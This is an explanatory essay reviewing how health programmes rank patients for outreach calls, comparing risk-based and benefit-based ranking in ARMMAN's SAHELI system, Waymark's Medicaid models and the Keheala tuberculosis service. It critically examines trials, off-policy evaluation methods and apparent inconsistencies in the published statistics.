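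The method predicts clinical outcomes and doesn't allocate calls, and all the feedback was simulated. The simulation also oversimplifies the problem by treating disagreement as error on one side or the other. A doctor who wants fewer emergency visits and a patient who wants a dry flat may both be clear about what matters to them, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each goal.

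## Should calls go to the patients at highest risk or to those a call would help most?

Health programmes that use software to choose patients usually rank them by risk. They predict how likely each patient is to have a bad outcome if nobody steps in, and staff start with those at highest risk. SAHELI instead ranks patients by benefit, using a Whittle index that measures how much difference a call would make. The three women from the first section are ranked in a different order under each rule.

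| | Chance of not listening, without a call | Place by risk | Rise in chance of listening from a call | Place by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rekha | 0.95 | 1 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Meena | 0.80 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Lata | 0.20 | 3 | 0.05 | 2 |

A programme with one call left would call Rekha if it ranked patients by risk and Meena if it ranked them by benefit. Over 100 such choices, ranking by benefit would lead to about 27 more women listening the following week.

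### Why pass over the patient in most trouble?

The argument for ranking patients by benefit is that staff are scarce, and a call that changes nothing uses time that would have helped someone else. If the predictions are right, this ranking prevents more harm per call than any other order. Sheth and colleagues give examples from Medicaid. A comatose patient on a ventilator has high predicted costs, but a care manager can do little for him yet. A patient at a specialist cancer centre may already have people coordinating her treatment, and another caller could confuse her. Someone who has just started insulin may have a lower risk score but much more to gain from help this week.

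The case for risk ranking is partly moral. Many people think the worst off have a claim to help even where it does less good. Patients are often hard to help because of what has already gone wrong in their lives, and benefit ranking will pass over Rekha every week as long as her numbers stay the same. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) accepts that there can be strong ethical reasons for giving priority to the worst off, and adds that doing so can fit popular ideas about who deserves help.

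A benefit score also depends on the help on offer. Rekha's 0.03 measures only what a phone call does for her. A home visit might do ten times as much, but a list that ranks women only for phone calls won't show that, and staff who see her at the bottom may conclude that she doesn't need anything. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (Zaccagnino, Girolamo and colleagues, 2026) describes software for the Italian health service meant to prevent this misreading. It records separately how much care a patient needs, which service would help most and whether that service has room. A patient who has to wait is recorded as deferred, with her level of need unchanged. When the data offer too little support for an estimate of benefit, the software makes no recommendation and refers the case to a professional. The researchers have tested the method only on simulated outcomes.

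A programme can resolve part of the disagreement by stating how much more it cares about the worst-off and multiplying each patient's benefit by a weight that reflects this. Rekha would rank ahead of Meena only if a week of her listening counted for more than ten weeks of Meena's. Many people would accept a weight of two or three, but ten is harder to defend unless missing the messages would endanger Rekha and not Meena.

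### Benefit is much harder to predict

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compared the two rules on data from five randomised trials. The trials tested grants for poor families in India, job training, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small classes in Tennessee schools. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but gains varied widely among people with the same risk.

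When the model could estimate each person's benefit accurately, choosing by benefit did much better than choosing by risk. This usually remained true when Sharma and Wilder added bias to the data, and when they gave more weight to people at higher risk. In one version of the weighting, a person's weight rises exponentially with their risk percentile. If someone at the 75th percentile counts twice as much as someone at the 25th, the person at highest risk counts four times as much as the person at lowest risk. So even a fairly strong preference for helping those at high risk doesn't necessarily justify ranking by risk.

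The model was accurate because Sharma and Wilder gave it part of the outcomes in advance, which no real programme can do. In most of the trials, the information recorded about people beforehand was not enough to predict who would benefit.

The best practical argument for ranking by risk is that risk is easier to estimate than benefit. To predict risk, a programme needs records of people it didn't call, and it usually has plenty. Benefit is the difference between what happens to a person with a call and without one, and nobody can observe both for the same person. Even for weeks without a call, SAHELI's average error for new women is 0.40, which is larger than the 0.27 difference in benefit between Meena and Rekha. Errors especially distort the top of a benefit ranking, because the highest places tend to go to people whose benefit the model has overestimated.

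A programme can collect better data without neglecting the people in most need. In *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026) propose randomly assigning applicants to priority queues in a way that still favours those with high risk scores. Because chance also affects who gets help, researchers can compare similar people who did and didn't get it. Lee and colleagues illustrate the design with data from a US housing programme.

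### The same patients in a different order

Sheth and colleagues compared the two rules at clinics run by Providence, a health system in Washington State. Waymark supplied the clinics' care teams. From May to August 2024, every clinic ranked its patients by risk. In September, one group of clinics, with 4,694 patients, switched to ranking by benefit. The other group, with 4,572 patients, kept ranking by risk until the end of the year. Care staff got a new list each month and did not know which rule had produced it.

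All 9,266 patients came from the top 30% for predicted risk, and the switch changed only their order. The study therefore tested a mixture of the two principles, using risk to determine who was eligible and benefit to set the order. Patients at moderate risk were not eligible, however much a call might have helped them.

The benefit scores came from a *causal forest*, a large collection of decision trees. An ordinary decision tree splits patients into groups with similar outcomes, but a causal tree splits them into groups for whom the programme's effect differs. In one group, patients who worked with the care team may have done much better than those who didn't, while in another they did only slightly better. Averaging over many trees gives a predicted benefit for each patient. The trees learned from the records for May to August, using data such as age, medicines, illnesses, past visits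 and the risk score.

In those records, patients who complete an encounter with a care team differ from patients who don't answer the phone, and some would have done better anyway. The method adjusts for differences in the recorded data, but some of the benefit it estimates may come from identifying patients who were already improving.

A causal forest predicts the effect of a single decision. Unlike reinforcement learning, it ignores how today's call changes the choices available next month. The study is still relevant to SAHELI, because the Whittle index measures the same kind of benefit when only the next week counts. It also covers the kind of patient that Waymark's SARSA model is for. If ranking by benefit didn't work over one step, there would be little reason to trust a version that has to predict many steps.

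The two rules produced very different lists. When Sheth and colleagues took the top third of patients under each, the overlap was only 20.4%. Two completely unrelated lists would have a third of their patients in common, so the patients at highest risk were, if anything, less likely than others to rank high for benefit. (If the figure is a share of all the patients on either list, unrelated lists would overlap by 20%, which is almost exactly the result.)

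Two doctors who supervise care programmes reviewed the differences. Benefit ranking favoured patients with newer diagnoses and fewer illnesses, but with more refused prescriptions, missed medicines and recent setbacks such as losing reliable access to food. Risk ranking favoured patients with several chronic conditions who had already been to hospital often. So benefit ranking did move many of the sickest patients down the list. The study gives results by sex and ethnicity but not by whether a patient had moved up or down, so we can't tell whether those who moved down did worse.

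### Can reordering a list halve emergency visits?

The researchers used a *difference-in-differences* analysis, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same months. This cancels out any difference between the clinics that stays constant over time. Before the switch, the two groups had almost identical rates of acute care events, about 188 per 1,000 member-months (one member-month is one patient enrolled for one month). The first two rows below show the published results for the months after the switch. The third row is a calculation from those results, which assumes that engaged patients' share of enrolled time was the same as their share of patients.

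| Patients | Expected events per 1,000 member-months | Reduction under benefit ranking | Reduction as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,266 | 187.5 | 92.4 | 49% |
| 2,845 engaged | 356.7 | 208.4 | 58% |
| 6,421 not engaged (calculated) | about 113 | about 41 | about 36% |

The effect is enormous for a change in the order of a list, and several things count against taking it at face value.

The third row is the strangest. Engaged patients made up 31% of the total, so a reduction of 208.4 acute care events per 1,000 member-months among them accounts for about 64 of the overall reduction of 92.4. The other 28 must have come from patients who never completed an encounter with the care team, and their events would have had to fall by more than a third. Voicemails and text messages may have helped these patients, but hardly that much. For engaged patients to account for the whole reduction, their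 events would have had to fall by about 300 per 1,000 member-months, or 84%.

Chance could explain some of this gap. The confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 72 to 113. If the true figure were 72, a reduction of about 234 among engaged patients would account for all of it, and 234 is within the published interval for that group. Sheth and colleagues argue that the overall effect is large because everyone in the study was at high risk. That may explain why there were many events to prevent, but not how the programme prevented them in people it hadn't reached.

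The clinics may also have differed in ways that changed over time. Providence and Waymark chose together which clinics would switch, based on which were ready and had enough past data. A clinic that is ready for a new system in September may also be improving in other ways that autumn. Sheth and colleagues checked for this in patients outside the top 30%, who were not eligible for outreach, and found no significant difference between the groups of clinics. This is good evidence against a general improvement, although one would be harder to detect in low-risk patients because they have fewer visits to prevent, and a change that helped only high-risk patients would not show up.

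They also calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole result. Theirs was 1.5, so a factor could do this if it were associated with both the choice of clinics and the rate of acute care events by a ratio of at least 1.5. The paper presents this as substantial, but recorded differences between the clinics were larger. Before matching, 18.5% of patients in the benefit group were Black, compared with 8.9% in the risk group, a ratio of 2.1. The researchers could correct for that difference because it was recorded.

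The E-value also sits oddly with the headline result. For a ratio of rates RR, with the larger rate on top, the usual formula is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

A fall from 187.5 to 95.1 gives a ratio of 1.97 and an E-value of about 3.4. An E-value of 1.5 would correspond to a reduction of only 11%. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the researchers used a version of the E-value for continuous outcomes, which first divides the effect by how much patients vary. The table of patients' characteristics is harder to reconcile with the main analysis. It gives about 0.09 acute care events per person before the switch, which is half the rate in the main analysis even if it is a monthly figure.

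### What whole programmes achieve

Both groups of clinics had the same kind of care team and engaged similar shares of their patients. Unless the teams in the risk-ranked clinics were doing harm, the benefit-ranked programme must have cut acute care events by at least half compared with no programme. Randomised trials of whole programmes are therefore a useful comparison, and few have found reductions close to that size.

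The best-known trial, in Camden, New Jersey, assigned 800 hospital patients with complicated medical and social problems either to usual care or to a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, report that the original analysis found no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days. About six in ten patients in each group went back to hospital.

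*Impact on health care utilization and costs*, by Heisler, Lapidos and Kieffer, reported a Detroit trial with 2,457 Medicaid patients, of whom 1,389 were assigned to a community health worker programme. That group had 4% fewer emergency visits than the usual-care group and no difference in hospital or total costs. The effect was small partly because the workers had trouble finding people. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Medicaid health plan community health workers have positive impact on care*, they reached 284 people, about half of whom went on to work with them. Even those 284 averaged 2.8 emergency visits a year, about 10% fewer than the control group's 3.1.

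*Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (2022) also reports a smaller effect than Providence's, with 17% fewer emergency visits and 34% fewer admissions. Neither reduction was statistically significant. Sheth and colleagues cite other trials in California, Tennessee and Philadelphia that found large, significant reductions.

The Providence result is hardest to reconcile with Waymark's own earlier results. *New Study Shows That Waymark Reduces ED, Hospital Visits for Medicaid Patients* (MedCity News, 2024) describes a study in Virginia and Washington that matched patients who had engaged with Waymark to similar patients who had not. Engaged patients had 22.9% fewer emergency and hospital visits over six months. This design tends to overstate a programme's effect, because people who engage may be better organised or more motivated than their matches. Yet in the Providence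 study, four of whose five authors work for Waymark, changing who came first supposedly brought a 58% reduction among engaged patients, on top of whatever the programme was already achieving.

Benefit ranking probably helped at Providence, but by much less than the published figure. Even a tenth of that figure, about nine events per 1,000 member-months, would be worthwhile because the change needs no extra staff. Measuring the actual effect would require a randomised comparison.

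### Women who never reach the ranking

Benefit ranking can favour people whose lives are already fairly stable, and the Camden data show how. Yang and colleagues went back to the trial and predicted, from information collected before randomisation, which patients in both groups were likely to take a full part in the programme. Among the likeliest fifth, 19.0% of those offered the programme were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2% of the controls. (This is shaky evidence. It rests on 156 people and one of several cut-offs, the difference at 180 days was not significant, and three of the five authors work for the organisation that ran the programme.)

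These patients had more chronic lung and kidney disease than the rest, but fewer had a substance use diagnosis and none had been arrested in the previous six months. Only 3.8% were homeless, compared with 9.8% of all patients in the trial. If the pattern is real, an algorithm that learned from these records would send staff first to sick people who have a home and a supportive family.

SAHELI applied similar reasoning before ranking anyone, leaving out women who had been silent for six weeks, often because of a wrong number. This took a separate rule because the bandit model only tracks whether a woman listened this week. In Dasgupta and colleagues' later trial, a woman had to have answered at least one automated message in the previous four weeks. Before the algorithm compared anyone, the team removed 42% of the 34,453 enrolled women as inactive, which left 19,970.

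A rule of this kind makes sense because a health worker can't help anyone by calling a dead number. But it doesn't distinguish a wrong number from a correct one that seldom reaches the woman, perhaps because her husband takes the phone to work. ARMMAN counts women who don't own the phone as at higher risk, and they are probably more likely than others to go weeks without answering.

Some of these problems are easy to fix once a health worker gets through. Verma and colleagues describe a follow-up survey in which 134 people remembered a health worker's call from a year earlier. Eleven of them said changing the time slot had led them to listen more regularly, and four said the same about changing the phone number. A woman who has been silent for six weeks may need the same small correction, but under the rule nobody can call her to offer it.

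The limits on repeat calls raise a similar problem. In the pilot figures behind SAHELI's 12-week gap between calls to the same woman, an early repeat call got 20% of non-listeners listening again, instead of 30%. Both percentages appear to be raw rates, so they probably include women who would have started listening again anyway. With 20,000 women enrolling each month, there was always somebody to call who hadn't had a first call. But the gap disadvantages women who need more than one conversation. Twelve weeks is almost a third of a pregnancy, and a woman who stops listening two weeks after her call has to wait another ten before she can get a second.

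By the time of the later trial, each woman could receive only one call. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that ARMMAN discouraged calling a woman again if her listening hadn't changed, and that the system in regular use had the same limit. They describe this as more effective and more respectful, and some women would surely find repeated calls a nuisance. The limit also makes the team's earlier simplifying assumption, that the gap after a call is endless, exactly correct.

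The Detroit health plans responded differently when their workers couldn't reach people. Their patients had also changed phone numbers, and many were at work or school when the calls came. After the trial, the plans let staff work evenings and weekends, and arranged to hire through local organisations that knew the neighbourhood. Such changes can raise the benefit of a call for the people a benefit ranking would put last.

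## How can a programme tell whether the ranking works?

Before using a new ranking, a programme will usually want to estimate from past records how patients would have fared if staff had followed it. This is cheap and puts nobody at risk, but it is difficult because the ranking didn't exist when the records were made. Methods that attempt this estimate are called off-policy evaluation.

### Scoring a policy nobody has used

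The simplest method, importance sampling, keeps the records in which staff happened to do what the new policy would have done and adjusts how much each one counts. Suppose staff gave housing assistance to 10% of a certain kind of patient, and the new policy would give it to 50%. Each record of housing assistance then counts five times, and every other record counts 0.56 times. For single decisions, the estimated reward is

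$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

where μ is the chance that staff would choose the action $a_i$ for a patient in state $s_i$, and π is the chance that the new policy would. Over a series of decisions the ratios multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as staff to choose each of ten actions in a row, that patient's record gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such patients can settle the whole estimate.

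The alternative is to train a model that predicts what happens to a patient after each action, then use it to simulate the new policy. This avoids very large weights, but where there are few relevant records, the estimate relies on the model's extrapolation. *Doubly robust* estimators combine the two methods. They start with the model's predictions and correct them using the reweighted records. In large samples, this gives the right answer if either the model or the estimated μ is right.

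All of these methods require records of every factor that influenced both the staff's choices and the patients' outcomes. Staff must also have sometimes taken the actions that the new policy recommends, with similar patients.

A researcher cannot tell from the results when the first requirement fails. In the earlier housing example, using invented numbers, half of 100 patients are about to lose their homes, but this is not in the records.

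| | Patients | Given housing help | Chance of an acute care event with help | Chance without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to lose their home | 50 | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| Securely housed | 50 | 10 | 20% | 30% |

Help lowers every patient's risk of an acute care event by 10 percentage points. But 22 of the 50 patients who got help have an event (44%), compared with 18 of the 50 who didn't (36%), so help appears to raise the risk by 8 points. A model fitted to these records will predict 44% and 36%. Reweighting gives the same two figures, because every patient appears from the records to have had an even chance of getting help. The doubly robust estimate gives them too, because the reweighted records show no error in the model's predictions to correct. All three methods therefore show help raising the risk when it actually lowers it.

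### Twelve points fewer, in a simulation

The simulator that Basu and colleagues used for the SARSA model is a neural network that uses 47 facts about a patient to predict how the patient's state changes after each action. They ran the 318 test patients through it twice. When the simulator followed the care team's actual decisions, 58% of the patients had an acute care event, compared with 46% when it followed the SARSA model's recommendations. The difference is 12 percentage points, or about 38 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 21.8 percentage points.

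That interval is about as wide as one from a randomised trial with 200 patients in each arm, but it is a different kind of evidence. It comes from redrawing the sample of test patients 1,000 times. The article doesn't mention retraining the network each time, and without retraining, the interval is calculated as if the network's predictions were correct.

The network was reasonably accurate. Given one patient who had an event and one who didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who had the event 78% of the time, and its predicted probabilities were off by about 8 percentage points on average. But these checks compare its predictions with what followed the actions that staff took, and the SARSA model recommends a very different mix of actions.

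| Action | Staff | SARSA model |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic-condition support | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use support | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health support | 34% | 4% |
| Housing assistance | 10% | 3% |
| Food assistance | 9% | 1% |
| The other four actions | about 11% | about 12% |

At least 44 of every 100 recommendations must differ from what staff did. Substance use support clearly fails the second requirement. Under importance sampling, each record of it would have to count more than 260 times on average. A simulation doesn't provide this warning sign. Because the SARSA model learned from the same programme's records, a misleading pattern in them could raise both the model's and the simulator's estimates of an action's value.

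There are plenty of examples of mental health support, because staff gave it in a third of decisions. But they presumably gave it to people who seemed distressed, and a health worker can hear distress in a person's voice without it ever being recorded in the file. The support would then look less useful than it is, as housing help does in the invented example. The model's large cut in mental health support could be a real improvement or a result of this bias.

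Basu and colleagues also calculated a doubly robust estimate of 11.2 points (interval 1.8 to 20.6). They conclude from the close match between the two estimates that unmeasured confounding is unlikely to have biased the result much. This doesn't follow, because both estimates use the same recorded facts, so unmeasured confounding would bias both. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review of how researchers test such systems, recommends treating agreement between estimators as a diagnostic and not as a reason to ignore their shared assumptions.

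The doubly robust interval is also slightly narrower than the simulation's. An estimate that depended on a few records with weights in the hundreds would normally have a much wider interval. Perhaps the researchers capped the weights, or perhaps none of the test patients had received substance use support, which would have left no records to correct the network's prediction.

The article reports an infinite "number needed to harm", which means only that outcomes improved on average. The article wrongly interprets it to mean that the recommendations made no patient's outcome worse. If 30 patients did worse and 68 did better, the average would still improve, with a net gain of 38 patients.

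The chart review is weaker evidence than it seems. Two reviewers read 200 cases in which the model and the staff disagreed, and all seven patterns they report favour the model. One pattern is "concurrent" help with housing and chronic conditions, which the model's one-action rule doesn't allow. Basu and colleagues attribute 65% of the reduction in events to cases that combined medical and social needs. They say the patients who gained most had breathing problems and bad housing, or diabetes and too little food. Among the patients who gained most, following the model prevented one event for every 4.2 patients. If both figures describe the same people, those people make up about a third of the test group. Yet the model recommended housing or food assistance in only 4% of decisions, while staff gave one or the other in 19%. Something else probably helped these patients in the simulation, most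 likely chronic-condition support.

### Why Waymark's other policies tie with behaviour cloning

A programme can put an estimate in context by comparing it with the score of a policy that nobody expects to be an improvement. The usual choice is behaviour cloning, a model that copies what staff did. The SARSA study didn't include this comparison, but two September 2025 papers by Waymark's researchers did.

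Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*, describe a method called HACO, developed on 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, extend it into one called FG-FARL. Both methods set aside situations with a high predicted risk of harm, then learn a policy from the rest. (A later section explains how they draw the line.) The FG-FARL paper gives the estimated value of all three policies in its main run:

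- FG-FARL: −0.165941
- HACO: −0.165941
- behaviour cloning: −0.165938

If an acute care event counts as −1, behaviour cloning is ahead by three events per million patients.

This is less surprising given how the policies are learned. Once the risky situations are removed, both methods fit a standard statistical model to the actions that staff took in the remaining 88% or so. This is behaviour cloning with about an eighth of the records left out. The reward affects which records they use, but the fitting step doesn't favour actions that led to better outcomes.

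The evaluation couldn't have detected much of an improvement anyway. It estimates the value of an action with the formula

$$Q(s,a) = \beta \cdot \psi(s) + b_a$$

where ψ(s) is a short list of facts about the patient and $b_a$ is a single number for each action. A home visit therefore adds the same amount for everybody. If visits help one patient and annoy another, the formula can only record the average, and a policy that sends visits to the right people gets no more credit for it than one that makes the same number of visits at random. For a system meant to match help to patients, this leaves out the main thing worth measuring.

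The copies are also poor. In the HACO paper, behaviour cloning predicted the staff's action correctly 11.1% of the time. Always guessing the most common of the nine actions would do at least as well, because that action must account for at least a ninth of decisions. In the FG-FARL paper, the largest published coefficient in the learned policy is 0.004, so a typical difference between two patients changes the odds of any action by less than half a percent, and the policy gives practically the same mix of recommendations to everyone.

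Basu and colleagues say they kept the evaluation simple so that it would be stable, and they reasonably warn readers not to read much into identical values. The tie is no evidence that the learned policies improve on existing practice, nor does it show that a better policy is impossible.

Basu and colleagues also tried a neural network, both to learn a policy and to score it. Across nine runs the scores ranged from −4.3 to +4.2. Six were positive, which should be impossible because the reward in this study is never positive. The published timings show about half a second for training and 0.00 seconds for evaluation, which may explain the impossible scores. Basu and colleagues describe the neural results as unstable and use them only as a sensitivity check.

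Luckily, the reward had a ceiling, so anybody can see that +4.2 is impossible. But the SARSA study's simulated event rate of 46% would look just as plausible if the network behind it were badly wrong.

### Records that suit the method better

Past records can support a much stronger estimate when staff chose patients in a nearly arbitrary order. Keheala, an organisation in Kenya, helps people with tuberculosis keep taking their medicine through about six months of treatment. Patients confirm on their phones each day that they have taken it. Anyone who has not confirmed for 48 hours goes on a list to get a call from a support worker, usually someone from the community with experience of tuberculosis treatment.

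Baek, Boutilier and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health*, used data on 3,594 patients from a trial of the service. On an average day, the list had 210 patients and workers had time to call about 26. The order depended on factors such as the time of day each patient took the medicine, which the researchers treat as practically random. If they are right, staff had no hidden medical reason for calling one person on the list before another. To meet the second requirement, the researchers allowed new policies to choose only among patients who had missed at least two days, because the data included no calls to anyone else.

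The method predicts how many of the remaining days each patient would confirm if called today and how many if not, then ranks the patients with the largest difference first. To test it, the researchers split the patients in two, trained the policy on one half and built the simulator from the other. They also tested whether a simulator fitted to the first half of the trial, when workers made about 46 calls a day, could predict the second half, when they made 21. It predicted well for patients who got no call (ranking pairs correctly 92% of the time) and less well for those who did (75%).

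| Simulated policy | Calls a day | Days confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | 0 | 54.2% |
| Keheala's existing order | 26 | 62.0% |
| New ranking | 12 | 62.2% |

The new ranking did as well as the existing order while using fewer than half as many calls. With all 26 calls, its gain over making no calls was about 38% larger than the existing order's.

The study also shows why later days matter. Baek and colleagues tried a simpler rule that picks the patients whose chance of confirming tomorrow would rise most. This rule raised that chance more than the new ranking did, by an average of 13.2 points compared with 10.6, but it did worse over the whole treatment. Many of the patients it picked would soon have started confirming again without a call, and they had fewer days of treatment left.

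These results are still simulated. Keheala had not used the ranking on patients, and confirming a dose on a phone is only a stand-in for being cured. But the estimate is considerably more believable than the SARSA study's because it is based on thousands of actual calls, made in an order that had little to do with which patients needed them.

### Rotation against the index

SAHELI's developers went further and tested their method on women in ARMMAN's programme. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women who had registered in February and March 2021 into three groups. Health workers made no extra calls to the first group, though any woman could still ask for one. They called about 225 women a week from the second group in order of enrolment, and the same number from the third in order of Whittle index. The health workers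 didn't know which group a woman belonged to. After seven weeks they had called about a fifth of the women in each of these two groups.

The researchers counted "engagement drops". Each week they subtracted the number of women listening that week from the number listening at the start, and added the result to a running total. A drop is therefore one week of lost listening, and a woman who stops for five weeks can account for five drops. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. Calling in rotation prevented 101 drops and calling by index prevented 622.

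| Comparison | Fewer drops | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Index against no calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Rotation against no calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Index against rotation | 28.3% | 0.098 |

The index calls reduced the decline in listening by about 30%, the figure most summaries of the trial lead with, but the decline itself was small. Without calls, listening averaged 3.6 percentage points below its starting level over the seven weeks (about 53,700 woman-weeks per group), and the index calls recovered 1.2 of those points.

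The first row also mixes two effects, that of making calls and that of choosing whom to call. Only the third row isolates the ranking, and its p-value misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Mate and colleagues count the result as significant at the 10% level. Working back from the p-value, the index prevented about 520 more drops than rotation did, with a 95% interval from roughly 100 fewer to 1,140 more. The ranking probably helped, but this trial alone can't rule out that it made no difference. (The published regression coefficient for this comparison is −0.0068, ten times too small to fit the other figures, and is probably a misprint for −0.068.)

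Mate and colleagues also report that, among women who weren't listening when they got a call in the first week, 31.2% of those picked by index were listening by week seven, against 13.7% of those called in rotation. This difference sounds more impressive than the one between whole groups, but the index picks women with good prospects, and some of them might have come back without a call. The comparison of whole groups avoids this problem because women were assigned to the groups at random.

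The rotation group's records were also useful because its calls followed enrolment dates. The researchers therefore knew exactly why each woman had or hadn't received a call, which off-policy evaluation requires. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* used seven weeks of these records to train the next version of the model.

### Training the model on who gets called

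The 2021 trial used a *two-stage* model, which learned to predict listening accurately before the system calculated the indexes. To see how this can go wrong, suppose there is one call left, and it would raise one woman's chance of listening by 0.10 or another's by 0.08.

| | First woman | Second woman | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rise | 0.10 | 0.08 | First |
| Model A predicts | 0.09 | 0.10 | Second |
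| Model B predicts | 0.30 | 0.25 | First |

Model A is far more accurate, but it makes the wrong choice.

Decision-focused learning trains the model on the quality of the choice. The difficulty is that neural networks learn from small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually leaves the list of women exactly as it was, so the training has nothing to go on. The researchers therefore use a softened policy, in which a woman's chance of getting a call rises smoothly with her index. Verma and colleagues write the resulting calculation as a chain:

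$$\frac{d\,\text{OPE}}{dw} = \frac{d\,\text{OPE}}{d\pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dW}\cdot\frac{dW}{dP}\cdot\frac{dP}{dw}$$

Changing the network's weights $w$ changes the predicted probabilities $P$, then the Whittle indexes $W$, then the policy π, and finally the off-policy estimate (OPE) of how much women would listen. Training works backwards through these steps to find which changes to the weights would raise the estimate.

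Any error in the off-policy estimate now directly affects the ranking. Training this way can produce a model that scores well only because of flaws in its evaluation. A good score on past records is therefore weak evidence that the ranking works, and a field trial matters even more than usual.

Verma and colleagues report one with 9,000 women in three random groups of 3,000. One group got no calls. In each of the others, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks, following the two-stage model in one group and the decision-focused model in the other. The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. The two-stage model prevented 181 of them (10%) and the decision-focused model 560 (about 31%). (One sentence in their review gives 560 as the lead over the two-stage group, but the percentages only work if both figures are measured against no calls.)

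Dividing by the number of calls gives a more practical measure of what each method achieved.

| Trial and method | Calls | Drops prevented | Per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, rotation | about 1,575 | 101 | 6 |
| 2021, two-stage index | about 1,575 | 622 | 39 |
| Later trial, two-stage index | 1,800 | 181 | 10 |
| Later trial, decision-focused index | 1,800 | 560 | 31 |

In the later trial, each extra week of listening by one woman took about three calls with the decision-focused model and about ten with the two-stage model. The calls cost the same either way, so changing the training method looks well worth it.

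The two-stage method's benefit per call was only about a quarter of what it had been in 2021. One likely reason is that health workers in the later trial called 60% of each group instead of 20%, so they reached women further down the list, whom a call helps much less. But the cohorts and follow-up periods also differed, and the estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain much of the gap.

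### Finding the women who would have been called

The p-values from these trials come from standard tests, which assume that each woman's result is independent of everyone else's. A ranking breaks this assumption, as the original researchers acknowledged, because whether one woman gets a call depends on how the others in her group score. The p-values might still be about right, but nobody had shown that they were.

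*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) provides the missing theory and a more precise way to measure the effect. The original analyses compared everyone in one group with everyone in the other, but in the 2021 trial, four-fifths of the women in the index group never got a call. Their data can't show what calls do, and the natural variation in their listening makes the comparison less precise.

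The alternative is to run the ranking on the control group as well, without calling anyone, and note whom it would have picked. If K is the number of women picked in each group and $R_i$ is how many weeks woman $i$ listens, the estimated effect of a call is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{\text{called}} R_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{would have been called}} R_i\right)$$

On average, this gives the same answer as comparing the whole groups and dividing by the share of women called, but with less noise. If listening varies about as much among the women picked as among the rest, the interval's width is multiplied by the square root of the share called, so with a fifth of women called it would be about 45% as wide. In simulations by Boehmer and colleagues, the intervals usually shrank by more than half, and by up to a factor of eight when calls were very scarce. This matters to a small charity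 because the older analysis could need groups up to ten times larger for the same precision. The later study of ARMMAN mothers' health behaviour used the same kind of control group.

Boehmer and colleagues then reanalysed the trial of 9,000 women. Neither the old analysis nor the new one showed that the two-stage model's calls had a positive average effect over the original ten weeks. For the decision-focused model, the lower end of the confidence interval for the average effect was around zero.

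The results were better for women called early. The calls had a clear positive effect on those the decision-focused model picked in the first week, and the effect stayed clear as the researchers added the women picked in each later week, up to the fifth. For the two-stage model, an effect appeared in the early weeks only after the researchers adjusted for differences in the women's characteristics. Following the women for 25 weeks instead of ten widened the intervals but in some cases raised their lower ends by up to half, which suggests that the benefit of a call lasts for months.

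Women called in week one had more time to benefit before the ten weeks ended than women called in week six. This could also explain the strong early results, so they don't prove that the index puts the right women first. The method measures only whether calls help the women that a ranking picks. Finding out whether another ranking would have picked better takes a direct comparison between the two, like the one with rotation in 2021.

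### Has anyone tested the Medicaid models on patients?

Zhao's review arranges the evidence for a health system of this kind as a ladder with six rungs.

| Rung | Question |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? |
| Identification | Can the past records support the comparison? |
| Estimation | Does the new policy score better on them? |
| Stress testing | Does the result hold up in other groups and conditions? |
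| Prospective study | Does the system help when people use it? |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? |

Zhao wants every study to name the highest rung it has reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation for a clinical result. The Keheala study reached the third rung and part of the fourth, since Baek and colleagues also varied the number of calls and the information available to the ranking. SAHELI reached the fifth with randomised trials. But reaching a higher rung doesn't make up for weaknesses on a lower one. SAHELI's main weakness is on the first rung, where the designers chose to maximise listening.

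The SARSA study provides an estimate for the third rung, but it has problems with hidden reasons and missing examples on the second. Basu and colleagues themselves call for a randomised trial. Zhao's proposed reporting standard would have exposed the missing examples, because it includes the share of recommended decisions that fall outside what the records can reliably support. For this model, that share would include nearly all of the substance use recommendations, which make up a quarter of the total.

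No prospective trial of Waymark's reinforcement-learning models appears to have been published or registered. A third paper from September 2025, *Test-Time Learning and Inference-Time Deliberation for Efficiency-First Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), considers how much time different outreach methods take, but its model also learns offline. The company's study at Providence followed patients forward in time, but it tested a one-step benefit ranking and didn't randomise the clinics.

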